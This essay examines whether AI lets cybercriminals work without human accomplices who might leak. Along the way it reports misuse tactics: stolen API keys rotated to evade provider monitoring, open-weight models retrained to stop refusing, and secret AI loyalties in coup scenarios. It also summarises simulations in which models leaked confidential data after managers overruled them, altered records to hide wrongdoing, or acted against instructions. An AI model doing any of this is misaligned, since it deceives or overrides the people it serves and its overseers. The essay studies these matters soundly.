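Coveware attributed 6% of cases in the third quarter of 2026 to "lone wolves", which tied with The Gentlemen for the largest share. Lone wolves had also ranked first in the second quarter, so the ranking shows no sudden rise. Attackers given this label do not necessarily work alone or use AI. The six largest categories together made up only 29% of cases, which suggests that the market has split into many small operations. That fits the argument about AI, but police pressure and disputes over pay could also have caused the split.

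### The jobs that still need people

In the cases Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets, turned stolen data into money and reviewed the results. One person can do all three, but turning the data into money usually involves outsiders.

The access seller's job seems to be among the easiest to automate. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them by mistake. This system and a similar one for programmers' stolen accounts supplied the way in for most of the breaches Anthropic linked to him. He did not need an access seller like Aleksei Volkov for those breaches, though he had the finds sent to a Telegram group.

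Laundering is harder to do alone, because someone has to exchange the ransom for money the criminal can spend. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. Such accounts could replace some of the people who move money for gangs, although Anthropic does not connect them to any ransom. Exchanges still have records, and their staff can answer questions from the police.

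AI is furthest from replacing people like Silent Ransom Group's agents, who visited victims in person. An AI that speaks convincingly could probably do the talking on the gang's phone calls well before any machine could pass for a technician at a law firm.

Using AI also adds a supplier, because criminals need access to a model. Some steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's paid account, and others buy access from resellers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. An operator who no longer has any accomplices may therefore still be sending his plans through a dishonest reseller.

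Outsiders like these make a small crew less safe than its size suggests. If a crew of three deals with five suppliers who could expose it, and each of the eight people has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the crew's yearly risk of exposure is 15%, compared with 6% from its members alone. A supplier would usually have less to reveal than a member, perhaps only an alias and a payment address, but police have often started investigations with less information than that.

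### A similar argument about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to political power. Until now, anyone trying to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse to take part. If AI could do their jobs, a small group or even one person might take power without their support. The paper's main concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to a few leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who have powerful AI that nobody else can use.

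The central idea also applies to crime because a plan that needs many people gives each of them a chance to stop or expose it. But criminals have never depended on cooperation as much as coup leaders do. A coup may fail the same day if half the army refuses its orders, whereas Conti could lose a coder and hire another. Hackers could also do serious damage alone long before modern AI. Replacing accomplices with AI therefore removes a weaker safeguard in crime than it would in a coup.

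The two cases also differ in who controls the AI. Davidson and colleagues worry about people at the top of governments and AI companies, who could shape a system's loyalties themselves. Most of the criminals in the 2025 and 2026 reports rented or stole access to a model whose maker wanted to stop them. They would have to run their own model to get anything like the coup leader's obedient system.

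### What AI companies can detect

An AI company can discover a lone operator who has no accomplices to expose them, because the operator's requests pass through the company's computers. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier, a program that flags similar activity. It also gave partners technical details so they could look for the same attacker.

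These records can reveal who someone is as well as what he is doing. Anthropic worked out that two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group were students at a university in Hunan, and that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. A defector might have known little more than that about a colleague who used an alias. But an AI company learns much less than a defector would about a group's quarrels, pay and leadership, unless members discuss them with the model.

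Stolen keys weaken this kind of detection because the activity appears to come from the keys' owners. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminals can also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, in which case each company sees only part of the operation.

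People outside Anthropic still help it find misuse. The company discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The case shows that an AI company may need someone to tell it where to look, although this tip did not come from a known defector.

In the example with a 2% risk per member, AI companies would need to detect about 86% of three-person crews each year to make up fully for the missing members and restore the 87% risk that a group of 100 faced. With the lower rate from Conti, they would need to detect about 44%. Nobody has published the real detection rate, and the companies cannot easily calculate it because they do not know how many criminals they have missed.

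A company that detects an attack can stop it within hours by closing the attacker's account, which a leaker cannot do. But the company decides what the public learns, and outsiders cannot check its report against the original records.

### Models that companies cannot monitor

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot detect misuse when a criminal runs it on his own machine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that the developer can no longer monitor the model, update its filters or withdraw access. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. Members of The Gentlemen had already passed around an altered version of Qwen for this reason.

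Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, monitoring delays criminals' private use of a new ability but does not prevent it. A lone operator who could attack 17 organisations with a monitored model in August 2025 could probably have found a roughly comparable model to run privately by the following August.

A 2026 attack suggests that private models are not yet a full substitute. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, but every attempt to reach it failed. He probably would not have tried if a model he could download for free had served him as well. But stolen access also saves the cost of powerful computers, and Anthropic is much more likely to notice people who want Claude than people who are content with another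 model.

Running a model privately does not always remove outsiders either. A large model needs expensive hardware, and a criminal who rents it must trust a hosting company. The Gentlemen's chats probably leaked through such a company.

### Models that refuse or report

A model can refuse to help, as a human accomplice can, but its refusal seldom has the same consequences. A hacker who quits takes his knowledge with him and may go to the police. After a model refuses, the operator can reword the request or try another model. In the Central African Republic, a propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants in an article meant to prompt security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

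A model that reported its user would come closer to replacing a defector. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media and the FBI while it was supposed to be producing audit logs from a company's documents, according to the blog post *What can be learned from scary demos?* The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench. Dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion* describes how the test gives a model access to email or a command line and four increasingly incriminating documents from a fictional drug company. The documents begin with falsified trial data and go on to patients' deaths.

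A second model then checks the logs for attempts to contact government agencies or the media, according to instructions quoted by Willison, a software developer. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80% of them, while OpenAI's o4-mini was among the models least likely to report. But giving a model a file full of obvious crimes and a working email account makes a report more likely. Real criminals make their crimes less obvious. The extortionist of August 2025, for example, told Claude that he was an authorised security tester.

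Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran more elaborate simulations on 13 newer models, with 20 runs for each. In one scenario, the model worked at an AI company that was about to publish a safety result, and found evidence that the result was misleading. Managers considered its concerns and told it to drop the matter. The model then sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of the 260 runs, three with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with each of six other models.

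In another scenario, a founder closing his startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the model to tidy the records. In 119 of 260 runs, the models altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in none of their 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did it in all 20. In a few runs, models disclosed the evidence instead. GPT-5.5 once passed what it had found to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors, even though the founder had told it to stop.

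In these tests, the models helped to conceal wrongdoing far more often than they disclosed it, but the two scenarios are too different for an exact comparison, and neither involved a criminal gang. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour in particular models, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. A model that disclosed nothing in 20 runs could still have a true disclosure rate of up to about 16%.

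The simulations also suggested that a model could help turn a person into a defector. When Claude Opus 4.5 could not send its evidence out of the fictional company, it shared the files with a hesitant employee and helped her word a question for outside researchers, which she posted. Another AI played the employee, so the transcript does not show how a real person would respond. A wavering gang member who confided in a chatbot might get similar encouragement, but there is no known case.

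### False reports and privacy

False accusations are a serious objection to models that report their users, because criminals are a tiny share of AI users. Suppose 100 of a model's million users are criminals, and the model reports 90% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. It would report 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent people, so about 92% of those it reported would be innocent. Security testers would be at particular risk, since much of their work looks like an attack. A company's investigators face the same problem, but they can examine a case before they contact the police, and a wrongly banned customer is easier to compensate than a wrongly accused one.

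Reporting also conflicts with privacy. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that a machine informing on its user is hard to call whistleblowing, because the machine's duty to keep quiet comes from the user's right to privacy. The paper calls on regulators to decide how much privacy people should have from such machines in their homes. It is more favourable to machines that alert users to misconduct by the manufacturer, such as collecting data without consent.

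Developers' rules currently favour refusal over reporting. The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, forbids them to act as enforcers of the law and lists whistleblowing as an example. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action on its own. Lynch and colleagues agree that refusal is safer when a model could be wrong about a user's guilt. Even without these rules, a criminal could choose a model that rarely reports anyone or cut off the model's access to email. AI companies' investigators are therefore a more realistic replacement for the defector than the models are.

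### How AI could lead to more leaks

AI could also increase leaks by leading groups to accept people they would once have rejected. Guru and colleagues found more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude in live operations in the second half of their study than in the first. Someone who can become useful in a week has invested less in crime than a hacker who spent years learning the trade, and may find it easier to leave. Students may also have legitimate careers to protect, which gives police something to bargain with, although the Hunan student wanted a job in offensive hacking, where his experience might have helped him.

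AI could also revive the grievances that troubled Conti. If an AI agent does most of a break-in, the person supervising it is easier to replace and has less power to demand a good share of the ransom. A group that needs many callers or office visitors could end up with a few well-paid leaders and a large, poorly paid workforce, like Silent Ransom Group's agents today.

Less committed members may be more likely to leak, but a group would need many of them to offset the effect of being smaller. If each member had a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, a crew of three would have a 14% risk of a leak, compared with 87% for a group of 100 whose members each had a 2% chance. The crew would need about 40 members to reach 87%. AI is therefore likely to increase leaks only in groups that stay large, such as scam networks and services with many affiliates.

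Nobody has published counts of criminal groups' members before and after they adopt AI, so the net effect is unknown. AI is most likely to reduce leaks among people who steal data remotely and demand payment not to publish it, since it can already do most of that work, and least likely to do so in groups that need strangers to make calls, collect money or walk into a building.
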